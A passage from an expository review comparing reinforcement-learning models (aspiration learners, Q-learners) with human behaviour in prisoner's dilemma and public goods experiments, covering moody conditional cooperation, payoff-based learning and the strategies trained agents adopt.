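Different choices by the neighbours would change this player's next move, but the player has no rule about neighbours and needs no information about them.

### When the moody pattern appears

Ezaki and colleagues placed 100 of these learners on a 10-by-10 grid for 25 rounds and ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of A and β. Each learner started with p = 0.5 and did the opposite of the action it had selected 20% of the time. The researchers then fitted straight lines relating the probability of cooperating to the share of neighbours who had just cooperated, with separate lines for players who had cooperated and those who had defected.

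The lines matched the human pattern when A was between 0 and 1 and β was not too small. The line sloped upward after cooperation and was flat or sloped slightly downward after defection. The results were similar on a random network with four neighbours per player and in groups of five where everyone played everyone. With A = 0.5, cooperation also fell for about the first 20 rounds and then levelled off, as it does among people. However, Ezaki and colleagues checked only the signs of the slopes and did not fit the model to individual human choices.

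An aspiration level between 0 and 1 lies between S and P. Defectors always earn at least P, so only cooperators can be disappointed. The learners therefore resemble noisy grim-trigger players, because once they start defecting, only random errors can make them cooperate again.

A simplified two-player case shows why the aspiration level, A, must lie between S and P. A moody player cooperates after R, defects after S, and responds the same way to P and T. If that response is to keep defecting, the player must be satisfied with P, T and R but dissatisfied with S, which requires A to be between S and P. If the response is to switch to cooperation, the player must be dissatisfied with T but satisfied with R, which is impossible because T is larger than R. Learning also matters, since a fixed grim-trigger strategy with random errors did not reproduce the pattern.

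The results depended on the aspiration level, A. With A = 2, between P and R, the learners resembled win-stay-lose-shift players. When no neighbour had cooperated, they were more likely to cooperate after defecting than after cooperating, which is the reverse of what people do. With A = −1, every outcome was satisfactory, and the neighbours' actions hardly affected what the learners did.

For the public goods game, Ezaki and colleagues used p for the expected contribution as a share of the endowment, and added a threshold above which a contribution counted as cooperative. Groups of four with a multiplier of 1.6 showed both ordinary and moody conditional cooperation when the threshold was between 10 and 40% of the endowment, A was at most 1 and β was above about 0.2. At a threshold of 50%, the response to others was weak. The result therefore depends on the threshold, which the modeller has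 to set before the learner can reinforce cooperation.

### Does learning create moodiness or only preserve it?

Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, started with players who were already moody and asked which ways of revising their behaviour would keep them so. Each of 1,000 players had three personal numbers. After defecting, a player cooperated with probability q. After cooperating, the probability was p × x + r, where x is the share of neighbours who had just cooperated and p is now a slope. The players began with random values and revised them by one of seven rules:

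| Rule | How a player revises q, p and r |
|---|---|
| Proportional imitation | May copy a random neighbour who earned more, with a higher chance if the difference is larger |
| Fermi rule | Similar, but sometimes copies a neighbour who earned less |
| Death-birth rule | Copies a neighbour or keeps its own values, with higher earners more likely to be the model |
| Unconditional imitation | Copies the highest earner |
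| Voter model | Copies a random neighbour regardless of earnings |
| Best response | Shifts its values towards what would have paid more against the neighbours' last choices |
| Reinforcement learning | Makes its last action more likely after a satisfactory payoff and less likely after an unsatisfactory one |

Under the five imitation rules, usually only one set of values survived in each run. The surviving set differed from run to run unless everyone ended up defecting. The level of cooperation also generally depended on the network, whereas among people it does not. Best response always led to full defection, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the neighbours do.

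Only reinforcement learning produced stable values that did not depend on the network or the starting point. With an aspiration level halfway between the payoffs for mutual defection (P) and mutual cooperation (R), cooperation settled at around 30%, and the average values of q, p and r were compatible with lines fitted to human data. Learners do not copy each other, so no single set of values can take over. Mutual defection also gives them less than they aspire to, which pushes them back towards cooperation. The learning rate affected only how quickly the values settled, unless it was close to 1, when they never settled. A hybrid of best response and reinforcement learning also worked, as long as reinforcement learning had the larger weight.

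Ezaki and colleagues object that the moody pattern is built into this model, and the update formulas support this. After a player has cooperated, p and r change by the same formula, so the gap between them shrinks by a factor of 1 − λ|s| each time, where λ is the learning rate. Once they are equal, the probability of cooperating again is p × (x + 1). This rises with x for any p above zero, so the only alternative to a moody response is full defection. The formula for the slope does not include the neighbours' behaviour. Cimini and Sánchez therefore show that reinforcement learning can preserve moody cooperation, whereas the simpler learners of Ezaki and colleagues produce it from payoffs alone.

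The two models also differ in their aspiration level, the payoff a player needs to be satisfied. Cimini and Sánchez reproduce the human pattern with a level between P and R, and consider a level below P "at least questionable". Ezaki and colleagues reproduce it only with a level below P. Both papers conclude that reinforcement learning explains moody cooperation, but their accounts of how people learn conflict.

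### A test on new human data

After the grid simulations, several of the same researchers tested the idea on 200 undergraduates at Hokkaido University. Everyone played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in groups of four and 20 rounds of a public goods game, in varying order. Half kept the same partners throughout each game, and half got new ones after every round. Each half made 2,000 decisions in each game.

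In the prisoner's dilemma with fixed partners, the students cooperated more when more of the others had cooperated, even if they themselves had just defected, which differs from the earlier moody pattern. Their own last action affected how much they cooperated overall but did not clearly change how strongly they responded to others. With changing partners, this response to others disappeared. In the public goods game, students responded to others with both fixed and changing partners, though less strongly with changing partners.

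The researchers compared four models: conditional cooperation, moody conditional cooperation, the Bush-Mosteller rule and the Roth-Erev rule, which keeps a running score for each action based on past payoffs. They judged the models by the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. In the prisoner's dilemma, Roth-Erev did best with fixed partners and Bush-Mosteller with changing ones. In the public goods game, moody conditional cooperation did best with fixed partners, but both learning rules did better than it when partners changed. Measured by average prediction error, the learning rules and the moody model were about equally good in most comparisons. Plain conditional cooperation was always the worst.

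This is respectable for models that ignore other people's choices, but the fitted aspiration level is a problem. In both games it was below the lowest possible payoff, so people in the Bush-Mosteller model are satisfied with every outcome. They become more likely to repeat whatever they just did, and the payoff affects only how much more likely. In the grid simulations, an aspiration level that low largely removed the moody pattern.

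With such a low aspiration level, the rule mainly models habit. It may have fitted well because some students were consistently more cooperative than others. The Bush-Mosteller probability depends on a player's whole history, whereas the two conditional models use only the previous round and the same parameters for every student. A fairer comparison would use a moody conditional model with a separate baseline for each person.

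Neither learning rule easily explains why students who had just defected cooperated more in cooperative groups. Under the Bush-Mosteller rule, a defector who earns more becomes less likely to cooperate. The researchers report that simulations of the fitted models were consistent with the human pattern, but any such increase in cooperation after defection would have to come from differences between players' or groups' histories.

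### What the average response leaves open

A model can match the average response without describing how anyone learns. Zheng and colleagues note that other learning models might reproduce the same behaviour, and that experiments have not yet tested the basic principles of reinforcement learning in these games directly enough. Cimini and Sánchez wanted to compare their distribution of q, p and r with the values for individual participants, but the human data were too noisy to estimate those values reliably.

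The strategy method gives a stronger reason for doubt. Half of the students in the original Zurich experiment filled in conditionally cooperative schedules before receiving any payoff from the game. Trial-and-error learning within the game cannot explain these schedules, although habits from everyday life might.

Aspiration learners also have no information about whether they are about to meet new neighbours, so they would not reproduce the reversed response of the Madrid volunteers in the control phase.

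The error rate in the grid simulations almost rules out pure defectors, players who never cooperate. An agent that intends to defect in every round still cooperates by mistake in a fifth of them, so its chance of never cooperating in 58 rounds is 0.8^58, or about 1 in 400,000. In experiment 2 in Madrid, 33 of the 169 volunteers never cooperated in 58 rounds. Ezaki and colleagues found similar cooperation rates with other error rates, but a lower error rate could allow many more pure defectors. Populations with similar average cooperation might therefore contain very different mixes of types.

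Both groups of researchers ran simulations with unconditional defectors, but they added the defectors by hand. In Cimini and Sánchez's model, cooperation fell from about 30% to 25% when a fifth of the players always defected, and to 20% when two fifths did, while the learners' own values stayed the same. Ezaki and colleagues found that the moody pattern survived even when half of the players were defectors. These results show that learners can coexist with free riders, but not where the free riders come from.

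The gap matters because other researchers already use aspiration learners as substitutes for people. In *Learning Nudges for Conditional Cooperation*, Kulkarni and Brunswicker (2024) trained a deep reinforcement-learning agent to play a public goods game with three aspiration learners and raise their contributions. Total contributions were 8 to 9% higher than in groups of four aspiration learners. To check that the learners were humanlike, they compared the learners' responses with those of Ezaki and colleagues' simulated players, so they tested one model against another. The groups contained no unconditional free riders, who would not respond to such encouragement. The paper's update formula also swaps the two cases for defection, which could push the expected contribution below zero.

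### Mixing learners with fixed conditional cooperators

*Evolution of cooperation in a bimodal mixture of conditional cooperators* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) combines two kinds of player on a 100-by-100 grid. "Hard" conditional cooperators cooperate whenever the number of cooperators around them reaches a fixed threshold. "Soft" ones are Q-learners, whose state is the number of cooperators among themselves and their four neighbours.

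Q-learners alone cooperated about 47% of the time. Adding hard conditional cooperators raised cooperation if their threshold was two or lower and reduced it if the threshold was four. At a threshold of three, cooperation was highest when about 30% of the players were hard conditional cooperators. With that mix, the Q-learners cooperated more to reach the conditional cooperators' threshold, but this no longer worked once hard conditional cooperators were the majority and mostly played with each other.

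In a second version, every player chose at random each round between the two ways of acting. With a threshold of three, cooperation dropped suddenly from 75% to 25% when the probability of acting as a hard conditional cooperator reached about 0.33, and it vanished at about 0.41.

Zhao and colleagues also describe the Q-learners as hump-shaped conditional cooperators, because they sometimes free ride when cooperation around them is very high. The evidence for a human-style hump is thin. The average preferences the paper reports for the learners favour cooperation in the two most cooperative states. The free riding appears mainly when the hard conditional cooperators have such low thresholds that they cooperate almost regardless of what others do, which makes exploiting them profitable. By contrast, people with hump-shaped schedules reduced their contributions in a one-shot game, where they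 could not learn that others would keep cooperating.

It is also difficult for these Q-learners to be moody, because their state counts cooperators without recording whether the player was one of them. A count of four can mean that the player and three neighbours cooperated, or that all four neighbours cooperated while the player defected. The learner has to treat both situations alike, whereas moody players react differently to them.

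In the first two versions, the modellers choose the mixture by setting the share of each kind of player or the probability of each kind of behaviour. A third version lets players switch between the two kinds of behaviour whenever their payoff falls, and the share of hard conditional cooperators then settles at 50 to 60%. But the modellers still supply both kinds of behaviour and the threshold, and they do not compare the resulting shares with human data. The model is therefore better suited to studying the effects of a mixture than to explaining why people differ.

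### Do contributions fall because people learn?

If people do learn from payoffs, the decline of cooperation in public goods games may have little to do with disappointed conditional cooperators. Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, argue that many players start out confused about the game and gradually discover that contributing costs them money. This should be harder when other people's contributions cause most of the variation in a player's payoff. They measure how much of the possible variation a player controls:

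influence = (1 − μ) / [(1 − μ) + μ × (n − 1)],

where n is the group size and μ is the return to each member from a contributed unit. The numerator is the most a player can lose by contributing, as a share of the endowment, and μ × (n − 1) is the most the others can add. With μ = 0.4, influence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 1.2) = 33% in a group of four but only 12% in a group of twelve. If the confusion account is right, contributions should fall faster in the smaller group.

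In the first experiment, 216 people repeatedly put coins into a virtual "black box" without knowing that other people's inputs affected what came out. When influence was 43%, contributions fell from 46% to 15% of the endowment over 16 rounds. When it was 11 or 12%, they ended at just over 50%. Because the players did not know that anyone else was involved, neither generosity nor disappointment with others can explain the decline.

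Burton-Chellew and West then analysed 237 published games with 17,940 participants. Contributions started at 49% on average and fell by 2.4 percentage points per round. They fell faster when players had more influence. Influence mattered less when players could see their group members' payoffs, because those who give less always earn more. In ten other games μ was above 1, so contributing everything was best for both the individual and the group. Generous people who understood the game would have contributed everything from the start, but contributions started at about 66% and rose faster when players had more influence.

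Burton-Chellew and West tested several models in which people care about fairness or group benefit, and none predicted the decline as well as learning did. But all of these models assumed that the shares of free riders and conditional cooperators do not vary with n or μ. If fewer people free ride when contributing helps the group more, conditional cooperation also predicts a slower decline at high μ. Burton-Chellew and West reply that stable social types would then mean little. But someone with a stable willingness to pay for others' benefit might still contribute only when the return is high enough. Burton-Chellew and West's data are also averages, so they cannot show which individuals learned.

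Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, separated the two explanations more directly by varying what 616 participants saw after each of nine rounds. Contributions fell by 3.6 percentage points per round when people saw only their own payoffs, and by 1.9 points when they saw only what their group had contributed. Adding payoffs to the information about contributions made the decline faster, although players could have worked out those payoffs themselves. This is good evidence that payoffs matter, but it is less clear that other people's contributions don't. Contributions did not fall significantly faster when people saw only their group's contributions than when they received no information, but only 21 groups received none, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

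The same design could test aspiration learning. Aspiration learners should appear to respond to others when they see their own payoffs but not when they see only contributions, while true conditional cooperators should respond in both cases. Burton-Chellew and Guérin analysed the decline in group averages, which does not distinguish between the two.

They also suggest that player types may really be levels of understanding. When they asked whether someone who wants to maximise income in a single round should take the others' contributions into account, 53% wrongly said yes, which is close to the usual share of conditional cooperators. In a round with computerised partners, 82% of participants contributed something, although no one else could benefit. However, 105 of the 153 people who had answered the question correctly (69%) also contributed in that round. Either the question measures understanding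 poorly, or people contribute to computers for reasons other than confusion, such as following a social norm.

### Replies to the confusion account

An earlier paper with Heinrich Nax, *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games* (2015), found that a rule for increasing one's own income best explained individual behaviour. The Hokkaido researchers tested a similar rule, directional learning, in which players keep changing their contribution in whichever direction last paid off. It fitted their public goods data worse than any of their other models. They attribute the disagreement largely to the statistical methods, so the case for learning in general is stronger than for any particular rule.

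*Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) compares the standard game with a limited-information version. It finds that simple learning cannot generate the changes in contributions that researchers usually attribute to conditional cooperators. This conflicts with the most natural reading of the black-box results, but both findings can hold if learning explains part of the decline in contributions and responses to other players explain the rest.

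Other experimenters have tried to remove the confusion. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some participants which strategies maximise individual and group income. The information had no significant effect on people's conditional schedules or on their contributions in a repeated game. In two later experiments, participants had to answer questions about the incentives correctly before they could continue. Only 2.5% and 4% then misunderstood the game. The researchers concluded that confusion does not explain cooperation.

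Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that the earlier experiments did not require players to pass a test. People who have passed one still cooperate, so confusion is not necessary for cooperation. But we cannot infer from this how many players were confused in the hundreds of experiments without the test. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, also reject the stronger conclusion.

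Another objection is the restart effect. The economist James Andreoni found in 1988 that contributions recover when a game starts again, although people who had learned that contributing is costly should still know it. *Investigating the Restart Effect in Social Dilemmas* attributes the recovery to a mixture of self-interest and mistaken beliefs about payoffs. Players may therefore still be selfish and confused, but the simplest aspiration learner can't produce the recovery, because it starts each new game with the same probability of cooperating it had at the end of the last one. In Madrid, cooperation also rose at the start of experiment 2, before anyone had received a payoff in the new phase.

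## Do trained Q-learning agents use the strategies that people use?

Pairs of Q-learning agents that train together mostly do not use the strategies that people use. Unlike an aspiration learner, a Q-learner can consider its partner's last move and estimate what a choice will earn in later rounds. It could therefore learn tit-for-tat or grim trigger, the strategies people favour in the repeated two-player game. But when Kasberger and colleagues put people and Q-learners in the same games, the algorithms usually cooperated in other ways, if they cooperated at all.

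### The same games for people and algorithms

In every game, a player earned 50 for defecting against a cooperator, 25 for mutual defection and 12 for cooperating against a defector. The researchers set the reward for mutual cooperation, R, at 32, 40 or 48 and the discount factor, δ, at 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95, which made 12 treatments. For people, δ was the chance of another round, and for the algorithms it was the weight on future payoffs.

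The researchers trained 1,000 pairs of algorithms for each setting and measured cooperation after training. In the baseline, the agents saw only the previous round and had a learning rate of 0.15. Each agent explored enough to visit every cell of its table about 20 times by chance alone.

Earlier laboratory experiments had covered eight of the 12 treatments. Kasberger and colleagues recruited 240 people in Düsseldorf and Potsdam for the other four, in which R was 40 or 48 and δ was 0.9 or 0.95. Each person played up to 15 games, each with a randomly chosen partner from a group of ten.

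### Who cooperates more?

The table shows how often people and algorithms cooperated, as a percentage. "Heavy exploration" means that each cell came up about 1,000 times by chance.

| δ | R | People | Algorithms, baseline | Algorithms, heavy exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 48 | 45 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 32 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 60 | 0.4 | 0 |
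| 0.75 | 48 | 68 | 31 | 27 |
| 0.9 | 32 | 36 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 80 | 39 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 48 | 89 | 66 | 81 |
| 0.95 | 32 | 52 | 38 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 83 | 55 | 85 |
| 0.95 | 48 | 88 | 60 | 91 |

With baseline settings, people cooperated more than the algorithms in all 12 treatments, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. In one of the other four, with R = 40 and δ = 0.9, people cooperated twice as often as the algorithms. That difference was not significant because Kasberger and colleagues used a Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the observations instead of their averages.

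The pairs of algorithms in this treatment differed sharply in how often they cooperated. The published average and standard deviation imply that about a third always cooperated and more than half never did, assuming that nearly every pair cooperated always, half the time or never. The test did not reach significance because the fully cooperative pairs ranked above the human groups, but the difference between the averages is far too large to be due to chance.

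Heavy exploration made the algorithms cooperate more than people, rather than less, in the two treatments with δ = 0.95 and R of at least 40. In most other treatments, it left the algorithms' cooperation as low as before or reduced it. The reversal also depends on averaging over all the games people played, including their first. In their last game, people cooperated 93% of the time in both treatments, more than these algorithms did. Heavy explorers that remembered two rounds cooperated more than people even then, at 97% and 100%.

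### Estimating strategies from choices

Researchers can read the strategy of an agent with a one-round memory from its Q-table by checking which action has the higher value in each state. They have to infer human strategies from the choices people make. Strategy frequency estimation, which the economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette introduced in 2011, uses these choices to estimate what share of a population follows each strategy on a list.

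The method assumes that each player follows one strategy throughout a game but makes occasional mistakes. The parameter σ, which lies between 0.5 and 1, is the probability of making the choice that the strategy prescribes. If player i follows strategy s, the probability of the player's whole record is

Pᵢ(s) = σ^(choices that fit s) × (1 − σ)^(choices that do not).

The researcher does not know who follows which strategy, so the method averages these probabilities using the population shares φ(s), then adds up the logarithms over all players:

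log-likelihood = sum over players of ln[sum over strategies of φ(s) × Pᵢ(s)].

A computer searches for the shares and the value of σ that make this total as large as possible.

Suppose the list contains only tit-for-tat and grim trigger. A player cooperates for four rounds, defects in the fifth and cooperates again in the sixth. In the first five rounds, the partner defects only in the fourth. Tit-for-tat predicts all six of the player's choices. Grim trigger predicts the first five but prescribes defection in the sixth, so a grim-trigger player must have cooperated by mistake.

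With σ = 0.9, the record has a probability of 0.9⁶ = 0.531 under tit-for-tat and 0.9⁵ × 0.1 = 0.059 under grim trigger. If half the population follows each strategy, the average is 0.295, its logarithm is −1.22, and the player is nine times as likely to be using tit-for-tat as grim trigger. If tit-for-tat's share is 80% instead, the logarithm rises to −0.83, so this record raises the estimate of that share, while other players' records may lower it.

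Cooperative strategies look alike until someone defects, and trained agents make no mistakes, so the researchers had each trained pair play 50 more rounds and made one agent depart from its strategy in three of them. They then analysed the other agent's choices. For agents with a one-round memory, the estimated shares were close to those read directly from the tables. Data on people contain no such planned deviations, and where people cooperate nearly all the time, there are few defections from which to infer how they would respond.

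The results also depend on the list of strategies. Kasberger and colleagues used 25. Twenty came from earlier research on people, and the other five included variants of a rule they had found among the algorithms. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), a study of people playing against an AI or another person, uses only six strategies and warns that a long list can overfit short records.

### What people and algorithms play

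The unfamiliar rule is win-shift-lose-shift, which cooperates only if both players defected in the previous round. Two agents that follow it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so each cooperates half the time. They change their action after good payoffs as well as bad ones.

The next table compares the percentages of people and algorithms that use each strategy in the four new treatments. The human percentages are estimates, and the algorithms' percentages come directly from their tables under baseline settings.

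| Players | δ | R | Tit-for-tat family | Grim-trigger family | Always cooperate | Always defect | Win-stay-lose-shift | Win-shift-lose-shift | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.9 | 40 | 53 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Algorithms | 0.9 | 40 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 43 | 18 | 7 | 18 |
| People | 0.9 | 48 | 69 | 17 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Algorithms | 0.9 | 48 | 8 | 0 | 11 | 3 | 15 | 56 | 7 |
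| People | 0.95 | 40 | 83 | 12 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Algorithms | 0.95 | 40 | 19 | 0 | 13 | 23 | 18 | 9 | 18 |
| People | 0.95 | 48 | 44 | 49 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Algorithms | 0.95 | 48 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 64 | 10 |

The tit-for-tat and grim trigger families of strategies account for 83 to 95% of human play in these treatments. These families include more lenient versions, such as tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after the partner has defected twice in a row. The plain versions alone account for 30 to 40%.

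The split between the two families is also less certain than their combined share. With δ = 0.95, raising R from 40 to 48 increases the estimated share of grim trigger from 12% to 49%, but cooperation by only five percentage points. Each treatment had 60 participants, which is few for estimating the shares of 25 strategies.

Even so, the human and algorithmic mixes are clearly different. The total variation distance between them ranges from 0.76 to 0.88 across the four treatments, where 1 would mean no overlap. If anything, this understates the difference, because the calculation treats everything under "other" as the same strategy. The algorithms' strategies are also varied, and with δ = 0.95 and R = 40 they are spread more evenly than people's.

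Kasberger and colleagues also tested the difference by fitting the algorithms' choices twice for each treatment, once with all 25 strategies and once with only those that made up at least 5% of human play. The shorter list fitted significantly worse in nine of the 12 treatments, according to a likelihood-ratio test. In the other three, practically all the algorithms always defected, as some people do.

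With 1,000 simulated pairs, this test can detect very small differences, so the change in σ is more informative. With δ = 0.95 and R = 48, σ falls from 0.99 with the full list to 0.65 with the human list, so about a third of the algorithms' choices have to be explained as mistakes if only the human strategies are allowed. With δ = 0.9 and R = 32, σ is 0.99 with both lists, yet the test rejects the human list.

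The test would also miss some important differences because it compares only which strategies appear, not how common each one is. If 90% of people played tit-for-tat and 10% always defected, a population of algorithms in which 10% played tit-for-tat and 90% always defected would pass.

### How win-shift-lose-shift arises

Win-shift-lose-shift is a strange strategy for a payoff-maximising agent to settle on. If the partner is about to cooperate, defecting earns 50 instead of R, and both players are back at mutual defection two rounds later either way. The agents settle on it because of how their estimates develop.

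Early in training, both agents mostly choose at random, so defecting often earns 50 and the estimates can rise well above what mutual defection is worth. As exploration declines, both agents may start to defect all the time. The estimate for defecting after mutual defection, Q(DD, D), then falls towards 25/(1 − δ), which is 500 when δ = 0.95, but the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection, Q(DD, C), barely changes because the agents rarely try it. Once Q(DD, D) drops below Q(DD, C), an agent starts cooperating after mutual defection. If its partner does the same at about the same time, both receive R, which reinforces cooperation. If only one switches, it gets 12 and is likely to go back to defecting.

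After cooperating together, the agents still defect, because their estimates for that state favour defection. The result is the alternating pattern. With R = 48 and δ = 0.95, the true values for two agents that follow it are:

- Q(DD, C) = (48 + 0.95 × 25) / (1 − 0.95²) = 735.9
- Q(CC, D) = 25 + 0.95 × 735.9 = 724.1
- Q(DD, D) = 50 + 0.95 × 724.1 = 737.9

Defecting after mutual defection is therefore better, but only by 2 points (50 − R), which an agent can easily miss. Its estimate of Q(DD, D) depends on the value of the state that follows when it defects and its partner cooperates. Two agents that make the same moves rarely reach that state, so the estimate may still reflect the earlier period of constant defection. An underestimate of just over 2 points is enough to keep them alternating. With R = 40, the estimate would have to be more than 10 points too low, which may be why win-shift-lose-shift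 is so much rarer there.

*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a similar route mathematically. With suitable starting values, Q-learners go from always defecting to "lose-shift" (the same rule as win-shift-lose-shift), and then to win-stay-lose-shift. The second change happens when the estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls below the estimate for cooperating. In the example above, the estimate for defecting settles at about 724, so the agents make this change only if their estimate for cooperating is higher than that. Otherwise, they keep alternating.

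The proof assumes that both players use the same table, so they change strategy together except when one explores. Kasberger and colleagues' agents had separate tables and much lower starting values than the proof requires, so the proof does not apply directly to them. It still helps explain why win-shift-lose-shift is fragile. Always defect, grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift can each be consistent with the values they produce, but win-shift-lose-shift and tit-for-tat cannot.

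More exploration should therefore expose the missed opportunity, and the simulations largely support this. When Kasberger and colleagues increased exploration to at least 100 chance visits per cell, win-stay-lose-shift became the most common strategy on average across the four most favourable treatments. In another version, agents explored in at least 5% of rounds throughout, and win-shift-lose-shift became less common but did not disappear. That version also reduced exploration more slowly, at the rate corresponding to 450 chance visits instead of 20, so the 5% minimum may not be the only cause.

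With a learning rate of 0.05, about 70% of agents in the favourable treatments always defected, compared with about 20% at higher rates. Changing the starting values did not change the main strategies, and a longer memory did not make the agents play more like people. With δ = 0.95 and R = 48, versions of win-shift-lose-shift made up 67% of strategies among agents that remembered two rounds and 70% among those that remembered three, while grim trigger remained almost completely absent.

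### What happens when agents change partners?

In the baseline comparison, each algorithm trained with one partner in a single endless game, whereas people played a series of games with different partners. This difference is important, so Kasberger and colleagues tried two other arrangements.

In the first, the same two agents played many separate games of random length, and their tables included an entry for the opening move. Cooperation rates remained similar, and cooperation still came mainly from win-shift-lose-shift and win-stay-lose-shift.

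In the second, agents in a group of ten got new partners at random after every game, as people did in the laboratory. Win-shift-lose-shift disappeared, and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy. The agents rarely learned tit-for-tat, which people use alongside grim trigger. They also cooperated less than 10% of the time unless δ was 0.95 and R was at least 40, whereas people matched the same way with δ = 0.9 cooperated 80 to 89% of the time at the two higher rewards. Human-style matching therefore led the agents to learn a strategy that people use, but it moved their cooperation rate further from people's.

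It is not clear why changing partners has this effect. It may be partly because new games give agents repeated chances to discover the benefits of grim trigger. In *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021), a learner faces a partner that always follows grim trigger. As soon as the learner tries defecting, the partner defects permanently, so the learner gets little further experience of mutual cooperation. A new game would give it another chance. But new games cannot be the whole explanation, because the first arrangement also had them, and cooperation there still came mainly from other strategies.

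The variety of partners probably matters too. Win-shift-lose-shift relies on two agents changing their behaviour in step, which is harder when agents keep switching partners. In a group with defectors, win-stay-lose-shift also loses repeatedly, while grim trigger loses only once per game. Training time may also matter, but Kasberger and colleagues leave that question for future research. Groups of ten trained for longer because all ten agents had to settle on a strategy.

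The finding that Q-learners play win-shift-lose-shift therefore applies to pairs that train together, not to Q-learning in general. The ten-agent groups are also more like a human population than the 1,000 baseline pairs are, because agents in the baseline never played against agents from other pairs. The baseline mix of strategies combines the results of separate pairs, so no strategy had to succeed against those learned in other pairs.

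### Trained agents and people who are still learning

The algorithms' results describe their strategies after training, whereas the human averages include people's first games. In the four new treatments, people cooperated 68 to 73% of the time in their first game and 86 to 99% in their last. Comparing the baseline algorithms only with experienced people would make the difference in cooperation larger.

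In *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder offer a possible explanation for this. In their model, experience and payoffs affect only the first move of each game, and every later move depends on what happened in the previous round. The model predicts cooperation in new data at least as well as more complicated models, and can also predict how cooperation changes with session length. If people mainly learn which first move to make, it might be fairer to compare trained agents with people on their responses within a game than on their overall cooperation rate.

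Stopping the algorithms after as much practice as people get would not solve the problem. With δ = 0.95, a game lasts 20 rounds on average, so 15 games amount to about 300 rounds. At that point, the baseline Q-learner is still exploring about 86% of the time, so its choices are nearly random. *Learning in Repeated Games* (2014) compared eight algorithms in a prisoner's dilemma and found a similar difference in speed. Only three learned quickly enough to interact with people.

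People come to the laboratory with a lifetime of experience in cooperating, which is an argument for comparing them with trained agents. But they gained that experience in many situations and with many partners, whereas the baseline agents are trained in only one game with one partner.

### Other comparisons with human data

The strong correlation Schaefer found between human and algorithmic cooperation is compatible with these differences in strategy. For the 24 human treatments, he measured cooperation as the share of people who cooperated in the first round of their seventh game. For the algorithms, *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* counts pairs whose strategies return to cooperation after mutual defection and leave neither player exploited more than half the time. This definition excludes pairs that use grim trigger, one of the most common human strategies.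 It includes pairs that alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which were one of the three main cooperative outcomes. Schaefer's agents never stopped exploring, so the alternating pattern can occur during exploration.

*Mimicking Human Behavior in the Stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma* (2025) reports that a Q-learner with a high learning rate switched to mostly defecting under about the same conditions as people did. Here too, the agent matches people in when it cooperates, which does not show that it uses the same strategies.

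Algorithms do not always cooperate less than people. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2022) compared people with self-learning pricing algorithms in simulated markets, where firms cooperate by keeping prices high. Markets became more collusive when algorithms set the prices instead of people. A pricing game offers more than two actions, so results from the prisoner's dilemma may not carry over to it.

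One way to try to obtain human-like strategies is to train an agent against human-like partners. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024), in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, did this in an online study with 1,847 participants. They built an imitator that drew its moves from the recorded choices of individual people, then trained a reinforcement learner to earn as much as possible against it.

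They compared the results with a theoretical threshold for cooperation that takes into account the risk of cooperating alone. If we rescale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0, the threshold is

δ* = (g + l) / (1 + g + l),

where g is the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator and l is the loss from cooperating against a defector. In their game, g was 0.6 and l was 0.8, so δ* was about 0.58. The learner always opened with cooperation when δ was 0.85 and with defection when it was 0.55 or 0.4. A significant proportion of people cooperated with each other even at the two lower values.

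The experiment tested only three values of δ, so the learner's threshold could be anywhere between 0.55 and 0.85. But it does show that training an agent with human-like partners is not enough to produce the variety seen in people. Blonski and colleagues chose the version of the learner that earned the most, and an agent that maximises its payoff against a fixed population has little reason to vary its opening move.

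## What makes learning agents differ from one another?

Identical learners with the same reward often end up behaving alike. In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues trained four deep reinforcement-learning agents in a video-game version of the prisoner's dilemma. Players collect cooperative or defecting tokens, and the balance of tokens they hold when they meet determines their move. When all four agents were rewarded only for their own score, they collected the tokens in similar proportions. The proportions differed clearly between agents when each agent's reward gave a different weight to the other player's score.

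A mix of types could come from chance, the learning settings, the partners or the rewards. If a modeller can predict before training which agents will free ride, the types are built in, and matching the human mix shows only that the modeller chose the settings well. The types emerge if agents with the same settings become different during training.

### Chance and early experience

Small accidents early in training can have lasting effects. In *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (2026), identical agents competed under four kinds of market conditions, each starting with a preference of 0.25 for every condition. One agent happened to win a few rounds in rising markets, and after 500 rounds its preference for them had reached 0.82. Other agents specialised in other conditions. But this kind of competition favours agents that find their own niche, whereas in a one-shot prisoner's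 dilemma defecting gives a higher payoff however many others defect.

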